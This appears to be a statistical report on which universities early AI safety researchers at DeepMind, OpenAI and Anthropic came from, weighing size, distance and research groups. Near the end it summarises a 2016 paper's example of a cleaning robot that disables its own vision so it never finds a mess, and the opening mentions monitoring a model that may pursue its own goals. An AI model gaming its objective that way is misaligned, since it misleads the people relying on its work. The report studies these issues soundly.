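A much larger group wrote the company's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. They would first try to train a model that does not pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a security team would with an untrustworthy employee.

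Only five of the paper's 30 authors were on the early roster: Legg, Everitt, Krakovna, Kenton and Mikulik, who had left by the time it came out. The other 25 include Neel Nanda, who was previously on Anthropic's roster. Leike had gone to OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Legg and Everitt are the only early staff with ties to Hutter among the 2025 authors.

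The list also covers more kinds of work. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to safety research, lists two of the listed authors, Four Flynn and Raluca Ada Popa, under a study of cybersecurity threats. It lists three others, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, under interpretability work, which the early roster lacks. Some of the change since 2021 therefore comes from a broader choice of subjects, as well as new hiring.

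Only four of the 30 have any education on record. Legg, Everitt and Krakovna remain under "other". The fourth, Alex Irpan, earned an undergraduate degree in computer science from Berkeley in 2016, according to his website. He was on a robotics team at Google DeepMind in 2023. His degree gives Berkeley one person under the any-degree rule, but it still has none under the doctorate rule. The profile *Sebastian Farquhar* lists Farquhar's research affiliation with Oxford but not his degrees. Because 27 people's doctorates are untraced, each of the eight universities could have anywhere from 0% to 97% of the list once chance is included. The 2025 paper shows that the staff changed almost completely, but it is not yet known whether the universities they came from also changed.

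In its 2025 recruitment notice, Google DeepMind dates its first safety team to 2016 and describes the current team as a successor to two earlier ones, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. One half of the current team works on alignment, including interpretability, and the other on the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The leaders are Anca Dragan (also an associate professor at Berkeley), Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor.

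The team now hires in California as well as London, but neither the notice nor the 2025 paper gives the location of individual staff, so a separate London count isn't possible yet. Any later rise in Berkeley or Stanford graduates could therefore reflect local hiring in California rather than moves to London, since one of the advertised locations, Mountain View, is only a few miles from Stanford. The early roster, though small, remains the better evidence of whom DeepMind attracted to London.

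## Whether the size of the universities explains the counts

Berkeley and Stanford each award about 2% of new US doctorates in computing. Based on size alone, we would expect about one Berkeley doctorate and one Stanford doctorate on the combined roster of 52 people. The count so far is one of each, but this means little because 41 of the 52 people are still untraced. Three more people from either university would put its count clearly above what we would expect from its size.

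Figures for all staff at OpenAI and Anthropic cover many more people than counts of safety researchers do, though few of those staff work on safety. In these figures, Stanford and Berkeley are both well ahead of MIT, which awards about as many science and engineering doctorates as either. Berkeley's lead over MIT could still come from its size, since it has almost four times as many students.

### The pooled roster

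The three rosters together have 52 people, counting each person once.

**Pooled roster, 52 people**

| | Doctorate rule | Any-degree rule |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1 | 1 |
| Stanford | 1 | 3 |
| MIT | 0 | 2 |
| NYU | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto | 0 | 1 |
| Mila | 0 | 0 |
| Oxford | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 8 |
| No doctorate | 2 | – |
| Not traced | 41 | 40 |

Because so many people on the roster are untraced, each university's share under the doctorate rule could be anywhere from about 0% to almost 90%, allowing for chance.

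MIT may have a third person on the roster, which would give it at least as many as the three Stanford has now. *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (VnExpress, 2026), a Vietnamese news article on the education of Anthropic's seven founders, reports that most of them came from leading universities such as Stanford, Harvard and MIT. None of the four founders traced so far (Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah) studied at MIT, so one of the others presumably did. That founder would add to MIT's count unless it was Daniela Amodei, who is not on the roster.

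### New doctorates in computing

The representation ratio compares a university's share of the roster with its share of some larger group:

R = (k / N) / (d / D)

As before, k of the N people on the roster are from the university, as are d of the D people in the comparison group. If the university's share of the roster matched its share of the comparison group, it would have N × d/D people on the roster. R is the actual number, k, divided by this expected number.

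The main source for new doctorates is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual survey of people receiving research doctorates from US universities. *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences for 2024, including 85 from MIT, 55 from Stanford and 44 from Berkeley. For 2023, the center counted 2,297, including 64 from MIT, 53 from Stanford and 50 from Berkeley. The total for 2022 through 2024 was 7,080.

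Berkeley awarded 142 of those 7,080 degrees, or 2.0%, so its expected number on a roster of 52 is 52 × 142/7,080, or 1.04. It has one person so far (Paul Christiano), so its ratio of actual to expected is 1/1.04, or 0.96.

| | Computing doctorates, 2022–24 | Share of US total | Expected on roster | Found so far | Ratio so far | Final count needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 142 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.96 | 4 |
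| Stanford | 150 | 2.1% | 1.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 4 |
| MIT | 191 | 2.7% | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| NYU | 76 at most | 1.1% at most | 0.6 at most | 0 | 0 | 3 at most |

NYU's figures are upper limits because it was not among the 20 universities with the most computing doctorates in any of the three years, and 26 or 27 doctorates were enough to be in the top 20.

The ratios so far are minimums because they treat all 41 untraced people as having studied elsewhere or having no doctorate. If all 41 had gone to Berkeley, its ratio would be about 40. The last column gives a more useful figure, the smallest final count that would occur less than 5% of the time if the labs had picked 52 people at random from those with new US doctorates in computing. That count is four for both Berkeley and Stanford, so either would reach it if three of the 41 untraced people had earned their doctorates there.

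A threshold of four is low, and a count that passed it would still leave some doubt. Like the earlier ranges, the test assumes hires are independent. It also assumes everyone on the roster has a US doctorate in computing, although four of the nine known doctorates come from outside the US. The expected numbers are therefore somewhat too high, which makes an excess harder to show.

### Choosing the year, the programmes and the field

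Most early staff finished studying well before 2022. The National Science Foundation's *Doctorate-granting institutions, by state or location* has 2015 figures for Berkeley and Stanford, which are closer to the right period. That year Stanford awarded 36 of 2,005 computing doctorates and Berkeley awarded 25. With these figures, the expected number falls to 0.9 for Stanford and 0.6 for Berkeley, and their ratios rise to 1.1 and 1.5. Berkeley would then need a final count of only three, and Stanford would still need four.

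Nationally, 2015 seems to have been an ordinary year. In the dataset *US doctorates by field*, the number of computing doctorates stays between about 1,800 and 2,100 in every year from 2012 to 2018. A single university's count can vary by a much larger percentage, so the 2015 ratios are no more precise than the later ones.

MIT's computing doctorates, for example, doubled from 42 in 2022 to 85 in 2024, while its doctorates in multidisciplinary sciences fell from 119 to 46. Part of the growth therefore probably comes from how graduates' fields were recorded rather than from a larger programme. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also warns that new field definitions in 2021 may make earlier years hard to compare with later ones. The computing totals also exclude electrical engineering, which the survey classes as engineering. In 2015 it would have added 65 doctorates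 to Stanford's total and 45 to Berkeley's.

A bigger problem is that the national total includes many programmes from which frontier labs may rarely hire. In 2015 Nova Southeastern University in Florida awarded 28 computing doctorates, three more than Berkeley, but few people would expect the two to supply equal numbers of researchers to OpenAI. A ratio above 1 could therefore mean only that labs prefer well-known computer science departments, in which case MIT's ratio would also be above 1.

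Limiting the comparison to the 20 largest programmes gives a harder test. They awarded 948 of the 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024. Berkeley's share of that smaller group is 4.6% and Stanford's is 5.8%, so their expected numbers rise to 2.4 and 3.0. Berkeley would need a final count of six and Stanford seven. A count of five from Berkeley would then be well above its share of all US doctorates in computing, but not clearly above its share among the largest programmes. (Large does not always mean selective, though, and NYU is not in the group at all.)

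Changing the total, D, can move every ratio above or below 1, but it doesn't change how two universities compare, because dividing Berkeley's ratio by Stanford's cancels D. The comparison depends only on the universities' own numbers, which vary by field.

The roster includes doctorates in physics and statistics, so counting only computing doctorates would be too narrow. US universities awarded 20,510 doctorates in computing, engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences in 2024, including 448 at MIT, 366 at Stanford and 360 at Berkeley. By this measure Berkeley and Stanford are almost the same size, each with 1.8% of the total, and the expected number on the roster is 0.9 for each.

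Harvard shows how much the field can matter. It has two people on the roster, Kaplan and Krakovna, but was outside the top 20 in computing in all three years. Its ratio is at least 3.6 against computing doctorates, higher than Berkeley's or Stanford's, and still at least 2.9 on the broader four-field measure. A ratio based on two people could easily be luck, but the people traced so far give no reason to single out Berkeley and Stanford.

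For NYU, the total number of doctorates across all subjects is easier to find. NYU awarded 430 in 2015, a little over half of Berkeley's 811, while Stanford awarded 689, according to infoDOCKET (2016). But these totals include subjects such as history and education, so they are a poor measure of how many graduates could have joined an AI lab.

The survey covers only US universities, so these totals cannot be used to calculate ratios for Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge or Mila. For example, there is no expected number to compare with Cambridge's count of one, Pedro Ortega. Canadian and British national figures could be added only if they defined a computing doctorate the same way as the survey. For Mila, the right figure would be the number of doctoral students who belong to the institute, not the number of degrees from Montréal or McGill.

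### Safety publications

Comparing the roster with doctorates tests whether the labs hired more people from a university than its size would suggest. Comparing it with safety publications tests whether universities that did more safety research also sent more people to the labs.

By this measure, the three leading universities in the main comparison are almost level. ETO counts 452 AI safety articles from 2019–2024 with an MIT author, 445 with a Stanford author and 412 with a Berkeley author. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) has more, with 646. Among highly cited safety articles, CMU has 126, Stanford 93, Berkeley 87 and MIT 86. NYU, Toronto, Mila, Oxford and Cambridge are all outside the top ten by number of articles, so none has more than 326.

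Authors at Berkeley contributed to 3.5% of the 11,829 US safety articles, and authors at Stanford to 3.8%. If the labs had hired in proportion to those shares, the roster would include about two people from each university, roughly double the number expected from computing doctorates. It would also include almost three from CMU. Nobody on the roster is known to have a CMU degree, but 40 people are untraced, so this is not yet evidence against the publication measure.

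ETO defines safety so broadly that these articles cover far more than the work of the people on the roster. A group working on fairness or on the security of image classifiers can add many articles to a university's total without training anyone in alignment. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the machine learning model used to find the articles sometimes picks up irrelevant ones. The count includes only articles with English titles and abstracts.

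The definition may also hide differences between the universities. Suppose half of Berkeley's 412 articles were about alignment or interpretability but only a quarter of MIT's 452 were. Berkeley would have 206 relevant articles and MIT 113, although their totals are close. ETO's university totals don't separate alignment from the rest.

Timing is another weakness, because Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI by 2017, before any of these articles appeared. Some of the later university research may even be a response to the labs' publications. Articles from 2010 to 2018 would be more relevant for early staff, but there were far fewer of them.

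In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a narrower sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from five companies and six US universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided the credit when a paper had authors from several institutions, so if two of four authors worked at Berkeley, it got half a paper.

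This method credits CMU with 878 papers on generative AI, Stanford with 828, MIT with 607, Berkeley with 421 and NYU with 411. Berkeley has about half as many as Stanford and slightly more than NYU, whereas ETO has Berkeley and Stanford nearly tied. One possible reason is that Berkeley's researchers spend more of their effort on safety. But ETO covers more than generative AI and gives every institution full credit for a shared article, so the two sources could just as well differ because of how they count.

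Berkeley and Stanford each have one doctorate on the roster. Measured against general AI research, Berkeley's ratio is about twice Stanford's, but measured against safety articles, the two ratios are almost the same. General research is the better measure for asking whether Berkeley sent unusually many of its AI researchers into safety, while safety research is better for asking whether the labs favoured Berkeley over other places that did similar work.

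Mila does much better in a count limited to conference papers. It gets credit for leading 46 of the safety papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 42 for Google DeepMind. However, the rule for assigning papers was lenient towards institutes. Mila received credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, while companies received credit only for papers their own authors led. The 46 papers are evidence that Mila is active in safety, but not that it is more productive than Google DeepMind.

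### All staff at the same labs

A lab's location and its general preference for certain universities affect everyone it hires, so comparing safety staff with their colleagues largely removes both influences. This is the right way to test whether safety teams recruit from different universities than the rest of the company, but it can't show whether the company as a whole favours Berkeley or Stanford.

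The clearest figures are for Anthropic. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an analysis of 1,680 engineers' résumés, finds 144 from Stanford (8.6%), 118 from Berkeley (7.0%), 80 from MIT (4.8%) and 73 from CMU (4.3%). Only about 230 of the engineers (13.7%) have a PhD, so the any-degree rule is the natural one to use here.

A random group of 25 of these engineers would include about two from Stanford, two from Berkeley and one from MIT. Anthropic's early roster of 25 has two from Stanford, none from Berkeley, one from MIT and 20 people whose universities are still unknown. Even if none of those 20 studied at Berkeley, that could be chance, because 16% of random groups of this size would include nobody from Berkeley. So far, Anthropic's early safety staff look much like its engineers in where they studied.

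The two groups joined at very different times. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, puts Anthropic's staff at 4,000 in mid-2026, up 171% in a year. At least 63% of those employees must have joined during that year, long after the people on the roster. If Anthropic's preferences among universities have changed since 2021, that change will appear in the comparison as a difference between safety staff and engineers.

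OpenAI's figures are rougher. The blog post *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (Mortensen, 2024), from a company that sells marketing software, lists 192 employees who had studied at Stanford, 167 at Berkeley, 107 at MIT, 41 at NYU and 40 at Oxford. It gives Stanford's share as 13.0%, which implies a total of about 1,480 people, but it also gives OpenAI's total as 3,531 employees. If the larger total is right, Stanford's share would be 5.4%.

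The choice of total reverses the conclusion for Stanford. Two of the 17 people on OpenAI's early roster studied there, or 11.8%, so Stanford's ratio is 0.9 with the smaller total and 2.2 with the larger one. The larger total probably makes the ratio too high, because it counts employees whose education is unknown as having studied elsewhere. But the smaller total also looks wrong, because just 15 universities would then account for about 70% of the staff. The raw numbers can be used to rank universities, but the percentages are not reliable.

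A companion post, *How Many People Work at Anthropic (Claude)?* (Mortensen, 2024), lists 69 people from Stanford, 56 from Berkeley, 37 from MIT and 18 each from Oxford and Cambridge. It lists 21 people separately under Stanford's business school. Some people may be in both groups, so Stanford's total could be from 69 to 90.

The order of the top universities varies less between sources than the numbers do. Briefly's *New ranking*, which summarizes a Business Insider article, describes a chart of where OpenAI's employees studied. The chart uses data from workforce.ai, which tracks professional profiles. Stanford leads "by a wide margin", followed by Berkeley, MIT and CMU. These four universities are in the same order in Mortensen's figures for OpenAI and in BestHub's for Anthropic's engineers. The three sources may draw on similar online profiles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than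 agreement between three independent counts would be.

OpenAI also grew by 90% in a year, to 7,000 employees in mid-2026, according to TrueUp, so almost half of its staff must have joined in that time. A chart of its employees' universities can therefore go out of date within months.

Trackers disagree on how many people work at a lab. TrueUp's figure of 4,000 for Anthropic comes from workforce.ai, which also supplied the data for the OpenAI chart. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* puts the number at 4,747 in June 2026. Palazzolo's *Anthropic* (2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information, put it at around 3,000 a month earlier. Growth during that month explains only a small part of the gap. If errors in the total are this large, a difference of a few dozen graduates between universities could come from the choice of tracker.

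Most of these employees don't do research. In Mortensen's breakdown by job, only 173 people at OpenAI (4.9% of staff) and 40 at Anthropic are in research. Many technical staff probably appear under engineering instead, but the totals also include sales and human resources. BestHub counts only engineers, so its figures are a better match for the early roster, even though they are more recent.

### Dividing by the number of students

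Stanford's lead over MIT among Anthropic's engineers, 144 to 80, is far too wide to be due to chance. A lead as large as Berkeley's over MIT, 118 to 80, would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Whether university size explains these leads depends on how one measures size.

The three universities award almost the same number of science and engineering doctorates. In 2024 Berkeley awarded 678, MIT 652 and Stanford 638. If doctoral output were the right measure of size, each should have supplied about the same number of engineers, and size would not explain either lead.

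But most of these engineers have no PhD, so the number of students is arguably the better measure. Berkeley has about 46,000 students, Stanford 18,000 and MIT 12,000. The difference is greatest among undergraduates, with about 33,000 at Berkeley, 8,000 at Stanford and 4,500 at MIT.

**Anthropic engineers by university**

| | Engineers | Per 100 science and engineering doctorates | Per 1,000 students |
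|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 144 | 23 | 8.0 |
| Berkeley | 118 | 17 | 2.6 |
| MIT | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |

Berkeley is well ahead of MIT in safety researchers per doctorate but far behind per student, so its lead in the raw count could come entirely from its large undergraduate body. Stanford is ahead of MIT on both measures, but its lead per student is only about 20%, which is small enough to be chance.

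Mortensen's OpenAI figures give a similar result, with 10.7 employees per 1,000 students for Stanford, 8.9 for MIT, 3.6 for Berkeley and 0.7 for NYU. NYU has the most students of the four, roughly 60,000, but by far the fewest people at OpenAI, so enrolment alone is a poor predictor of how many people from a university work there.

Both measures are imperfect. Dividing by all students makes MIT look stronger than it would in a comparison of technical degrees, because nearly all its students take technical subjects, while Berkeley, Stanford and NYU also teach many students who would never apply for an engineering job. Dividing by doctorates is too narrow, because it leaves out the bachelor's and master's graduates who make up most of the engineers. The best measure would be technical degrees at every level, which would probably put Berkeley between its two positions in the table.

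Stanford still leads Berkeley relative to both doctorates and students. Among Anthropic's engineers, Stanford has about 30% more per doctorate and three times as many per student. Size can't explain this lead, because Berkeley is larger on both measures.

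## Whether distance explains the counts

San Francisco Bay Area firms of all kinds hire many PhDs from Berkeley and Stanford. If safety hiring followed the usual pattern, the two universities together would supply roughly 19% to 28% of the PhDs at a San Francisco lab. Two of the four doctorates known so far at OpenAI and Anthropic are from these universities, which is above that range but could easily be luck. If nearness drives hiring, DeepMind in London should hire a smaller share of its PhDs from the two, but too few people on its roster have been traced to tell.

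### How far new PhDs move

Stephan (2007), in *Wrapping It Up in a Person*, followed new science and engineering PhDs from US universities into industry, using the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which about 92% of new PhDs complete. Graduates give the name and location of their next employer, but nobody had turned the answers about industry jobs into usable data. Stephan coded almost 22,000 of these answers, given from 1997 to 2002.

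Only 37% of these PhDs took a job in the state where they trained, compared with about 65% of people entering industry with a master's degree. Those who left their metropolitan area in the first three years moved an average of 835 miles. Stephan concluded that firms recruit PhDs in a national market and that researchers may have overrated the importance of being near a university.

California was an exception, with 69% staying. The National Science Board's *Patterns of Mobility of New S&E PhDs into the Business Sector* (2018) extended the analysis to 2001–2015 and found a similar pattern. California kept 6,180 of the 8,690 PhDs it trained for industry (71.1%), while Massachusetts, the home of MIT, kept 1,556 of 3,379 (46.0%).

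These figures cover only people who had a definite industry job when they graduated. About three times as many PhDs eventually work in industry, many of them after a postdoc. Of the safety staff traced so far, Paul Christiano went to OpenAI as a doctoral student, but Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving held other jobs first. Someone who trained far away may also have moved to the Bay Area years before a lab hired them, or gone there for one of the more recent safety fellowships.

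*Capturing Knowledge* (Sumell, Stephan and Adams, 2009) used about 10,000 of the same records to examine who stays. Existing ties to a place mattered most. Other things being equal, working part-time in the last year of the doctorate raised the chance of staying in the state by 20 percentage points. A first degree from the same state raised it by 11 points, and returning to a previous employer by 10. A temporary visa and a fellowship each lowered it by about 6 points. Age and children made no clear difference.

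The team found that graduates of top-rated programmes were more likely to leave the area in several fields, including engineering, and in computer science when the team counted only the top ten programmes. Graduates were also more likely to stay in areas with many patents, a large technology industry and plenty of jobs for PhDs. Both findings apply to Berkeley and Stanford, but the jobs seem to have mattered more in the Bay Area. It kept 58.9% of its new industrial PhDs, the highest rate among the areas that produced large numbers of them, while Urbana-Champaign, home of the University of Illinois, kept 3.2%.

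About 36% of computer scientists stayed in their state, the same as for all fields, and 31% stayed in their metropolitan area, compared with 27% for all fields. Neither study breaks down computing rates by university, but the two sets of rates are similar, so the rates for all science and engineering are a reasonable substitute.

### The share to expect at a San Francisco lab

A stay rate describes where graduates go, not where a firm's staff come from. California could keep most of its PhDs and still fill most of its jobs with people from other states. An estimate of where a San Francisco lab's staff come from therefore has to start with the people local firms hired.

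Bay Area firms hired 1,369 new PhDs in 1997–99, according to Sumell and colleagues, and 416 of them (30.4%) had trained in the area. Some of the 416 must have come from smaller local universities. Stephan counts 732 PhDs from Stanford and 579 from Berkeley who went into industry. (The table's heading gives the years as 2000–2002, but the totals fit only the full six years.) Half of their combined 1,311 is about 656, and the whole area produced 706 in 1997–99, so the two universities account for about 93%. If their graduates stayed at the same rate as other local PhDs, their share of Bay Area hires was

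416/1,369 × 656/706 = 28%

Dividing this in proportion to their graduates gives Stanford about 16% and Berkeley about 12%.

The estimate is probably too high for the years when the labs were hiring. West Coast firms grew faster than West Coast universities, so they took more people from elsewhere. In the Pacific states, the locally trained share of new industrial PhDs fell from 50% in 1997–99 to 40% in 2011–15. If the Bay Area's share fell by the same proportion, the estimate drops to 23%.

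The statewide figures give a third estimate. California firms hired 13,150 new PhDs in 2001–2015, of whom 47.0% had trained in California. Berkeley and Stanford produced 41% of the state's industrial PhDs in Stephan's period, so they would account for about 19% of those hires. This is probably too low for San Francisco, because it assumes a Berkeley graduate is as likely to work for a firm in San Diego as for one in San Francisco.

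| Basis of the estimate | Share of hires who trained locally | Part from Berkeley or Stanford | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area firms, 1997–99 | 30% | 93% | 28% |
| The same, adjusted to 2011–15 | 24% | 93% | 23% |
| California firms, 2001–15 | 47% | 41% | 19% |

All three estimates assume that a safety team hires from the same mix of fields as other firms and that it hires new PhDs. Neither assumption is quite true. Nearly half of the PhDs in Stephan's data are engineers, and several of the known safety staff were not new graduates.

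Even so, the estimates show that location can have a large effect. Berkeley and Stanford produced 6.0% of the PhDs in Stephan's study. A lab that took 19% to 28% of its PhDs from them would have a representation ratio of between three and five, without any special interest in their safety research. A ratio of 2 or 3 would be ordinary for a San Francisco employer, though it might look impressive if only the universities' size were considered.

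The four known doctorates at OpenAI and Anthropic are from Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton and Harvard, one each. If only size and distance mattered, Berkeley and Stanford would still account for two or more of four doctorates between 17% and 32% of the time. More names would help. If 20 of the 39 people at the two labs turned out to have doctorates, we would expect four to six from Berkeley and Stanford, and would need eight to ten to show that something besides size and distance mattered.

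Distance helps explain why Anthropic has more engineers from Stanford and Berkeley than from MIT, relative to the universities' size. For every doctorate awarded in science and engineering, Anthropic has 1.8 times as many engineers from Stanford as from MIT, and 1.4 times as many from Berkeley. Among PhDs who took jobs in industry in 2001–2015, 77% of those from the Pacific states worked there, compared with 17% of those from New England. If Anthropic's engineers followed that pattern, Stanford and Berkeley would each lead MIT by about 4.5 to 1. Their actual leads are much smaller, so MIT seems to do better at Anthropic than its location would suggest. However, most of these engineers have no PhD, and MIT graduates may be more willing to move west than other New England graduates.

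Distance can't explain why Stanford has more engineers at Anthropic than Berkeley does, since Berkeley is closer to San Francisco. A simpler explanation is that more Stanford graduates go into industry. Stanford sent 26% more PhDs into industry than Berkeley did in the period Stephan studied, and it has 22% more engineers at Anthropic. The percentages are close, but they are two decades apart and describe different kinds of graduates.

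### London as a contrast

The table below shows whether the labs favoured the universities closest to them. It includes only people with a known doctorate from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge. Irving worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, but the test can include each person only once, so he is counted under OpenAI, where he worked first.

| | Berkeley or Stanford | Oxford or Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
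| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 (Christiano, Irving) | 0 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 1 (Pedro Ortega) |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the labs and universities go together. It multiplies the two numbers on the diagonal that nearness predicts and divides by the product of the other two. A value of 1 means no connection. Here the calculation divides by zero, so the ratio is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a half to every cell, which gives

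(2.5 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 15

That looks like a strong connection, but it depends on very few people. Counting Irving at DeepMind instead would cut the ratio to 3.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a table. If the three people's universities were assigned at random, two to the San Francisco labs and one to DeepMind, the Oxford or Cambridge one would go to DeepMind one time in three. The p-value is therefore 0.33, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The any-degree rule adds Amodei and Jared Kaplan, whose first degrees are from Stanford, and the p-value falls to 0.20.

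A table needs at least seven people to pass the 0.05 threshold, even if all of them went to the nearer lab. To pass under the doctorate rule, at least four of the 41 untraced people would have to come from these universities, and all of those would have to have gone to the nearer lab. Under the any-degree rule, two would be enough.

A convincing result would show that nearness matters, but not whether anything else does. Suppose the San Francisco labs had 20 people from Berkeley and Stanford and two from Oxford and Cambridge, while DeepMind had four and 12. The odds ratio would be 30. If Berkeley and Stanford had supplied half as many people to both cities, the numbers would be 10 and two in San Francisco, and two and 12 in London. The ratio would still be 30, so it cannot detect an advantage that Berkeley and Stanford have equally in both cities.

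If the two universities had such an advantage, their graduates would be at DeepMind too, but Irving is the only one known so far. DeepMind was clearly willing to recruit from far away, since two of its researchers earned their doctorates in Canberra. The scarcity of Berkeley and Stanford doctorates there is therefore slightly stronger evidence against such an advantage, though most of the roster is still untraced.

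San Francisco and London also differ in pay and research interests, and moving between them usually requires a visa. A strong contrast between the labs could partly reflect these factors rather than distance.

### Why the labs chose their cities

Hiring might look local because the labs set up where the researchers already were. Demis Hassabis gives a similar reason for keeping DeepMind in London after Google bought it. He wanted to show that Britain could build such a company, but the main reason was that "I knew there was the talent here" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He said American firms were overlooking those people, so DeepMind expected no competition for them for four or five years.

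The American Bazaar reports that Hassabis has also named Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College and University College London as a key advantage. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman instead valued London partly for its distance from Silicon Valley's habits, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*, and added that the best people will often work anywhere in the world.

Hassabis was talking about AI talent in general, not safety researchers, and was looking back after 16 years. The safety roster fits Suleyman's remark at least as well, since only one of its six known doctorates is from a British university. But Hassabis's account still makes London a weaker test of distance, because the local universities may be part of the reason DeepMind stayed there.

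In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026, Amodei said that she and her brother Dario, who grew up in San Francisco, "never had a question" about where to start the company because they wanted to be at home. She did not mention Berkeley, Stanford or the supply of researchers. All seven founders on the roster had worked at OpenAI, so the company also had a practical reason to stay in the same city.

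OpenAI's reasons for choosing the Bay Area are less clear. In a June 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed starting with seven to ten people and offered them a spare building in Mountain View, a few miles from Stanford. Nobody in the released emails from that year discusses another city or explains the choice, and the available building may have been reason enough.

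OpenAI's founders worried a great deal about recruiting, and in one case their location was an obstacle. In early 2016 Greg Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google, and told Elon Musk that Goodfellow cared less about money than about being able to buy a house in the expensive Bay Area.

Brockman's *My path to OpenAI* gives better evidence that researchers came before the lab. About a month after his message, Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, next to Stanford, to discuss whether to create a lab. The guest list included Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah, all later on OpenAI's safety roster. Brockman was already friends with Amodei and Olah and knew Christiano from college. After dinner, Altman drove him back to San Francisco. OpenAI began work there in Brockman's apartment in January 2016, according to a podcast description on Audioboom.

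OpenAI's founders knew some of its first safety researchers before the company existed. The founders' friendships and homes probably influenced where they put the office as much as any plan to hire from particular universities did. Christiano was a Berkeley student at the time, but Brockman had known him since college on the other side of the country.

The expected share of 19% to 28% already includes some of this reverse influence, because it comes from other Bay Area firms, some of which were there because of Stanford and Berkeley. Sumell and colleagues suggest that cities with many highly skilled graduates attract companies, which then attract more skilled people and keep more local graduates. Treating the whole expected share as an effect of distance therefore understates the universities' influence.

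### The later London offices

OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun hiring in London. Exa's *openai Headquarters & Office Locations* (2026), an automatically generated directory, lists an OpenAI research and business office there. Anthropic was recruiting research engineers in London by December 2025, including for alignment work, according to discovr's *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map*, a recruiter's report.

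The labs hire research staff in London, which they would have less reason to do if every good researcher were willing to move to San Francisco. This suggests that distance still limits whom they can recruit, although a London office also serves customers and puts a company near European governments.

The recruiter listed 94 candidates for the Anthropic jobs. Eleven had studied at Cambridge and six at Oxford, which is 18% of the list. Neither Berkeley nor Stanford was among the eight most common universities, so each had at most three candidates. The recruiter also looked at 61 engineers already at Anthropic and found that they tended to come from Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but gave no numbers for those universities.

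We would expect this pattern if distance mattered, but it is weak evidence. The recruiter chose the candidates for jobs in London, searched mainly among companies with European offices, and did not report whether Anthropic hired any of them. A third of the candidates already worked at Google DeepMind, so the sample partly reflects DeepMind's earlier hiring. Also, 61% of the candidates had moved to another country for work, compared with 30% of the Anthropic engineers. Many of the people a London office could hire had therefore already shown that they would move for a job.

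## Berkeley and Stanford research groups and how their members reached the labs

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) trains doctoral students to work on AI safety, which gives the university an advantage beyond its size and location. At least six former members have gone on to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. But the first of the six finished in 2020, so the center explains little about whom the labs hired before then. Earlier recruits from Berkeley and Stanford had mostly trained in other fields, such as robotics or the theory of algorithms.

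### From a research group to a lab

Students usually move from a professor's group to a company in stages. A student writes a paper with someone at the company, or the professor takes a post there and can vouch for the student. The student then interns there for a summer, and so has already worked with people at the company by the time it offers a job.

OpenAI's first year has several examples. In January 2017 Brockman announced that seven former interns had become full-time staff. Paul Christiano came from Berkeley and Jonathan Ho from Stanford, while Rocky Duan had just helped teach Berkeley's course on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. But Catherine Olsson and Prafulla Dhariwal came from MIT, so the route was also open to people from across the country. Of the seven, only Christiano and Olsson are on the early safety rosters. (The same notice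 records that Tom Brown studied at MIT, which brings MIT level with Stanford at three people under the any-degree rule.)

### The authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, before most of the papers used for the rosters, six researchers from two labs and two universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper described five ways an AI system could cause an accident, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, disable its own vision so that it never finds a mess, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also learn badly because people can't check its work often enough, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been speculative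 and that researchers needed to base it on real machine learning.

| | Post in June 2016 | Doctorate | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Princeton | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | None | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Stanford | OpenAI, Berkeley, Transluce |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | Berkeley | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US government |
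| John Schulman | OpenAI | Berkeley | Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Dandelion Mané | Google Brain | Not traced | Protocol Labs |

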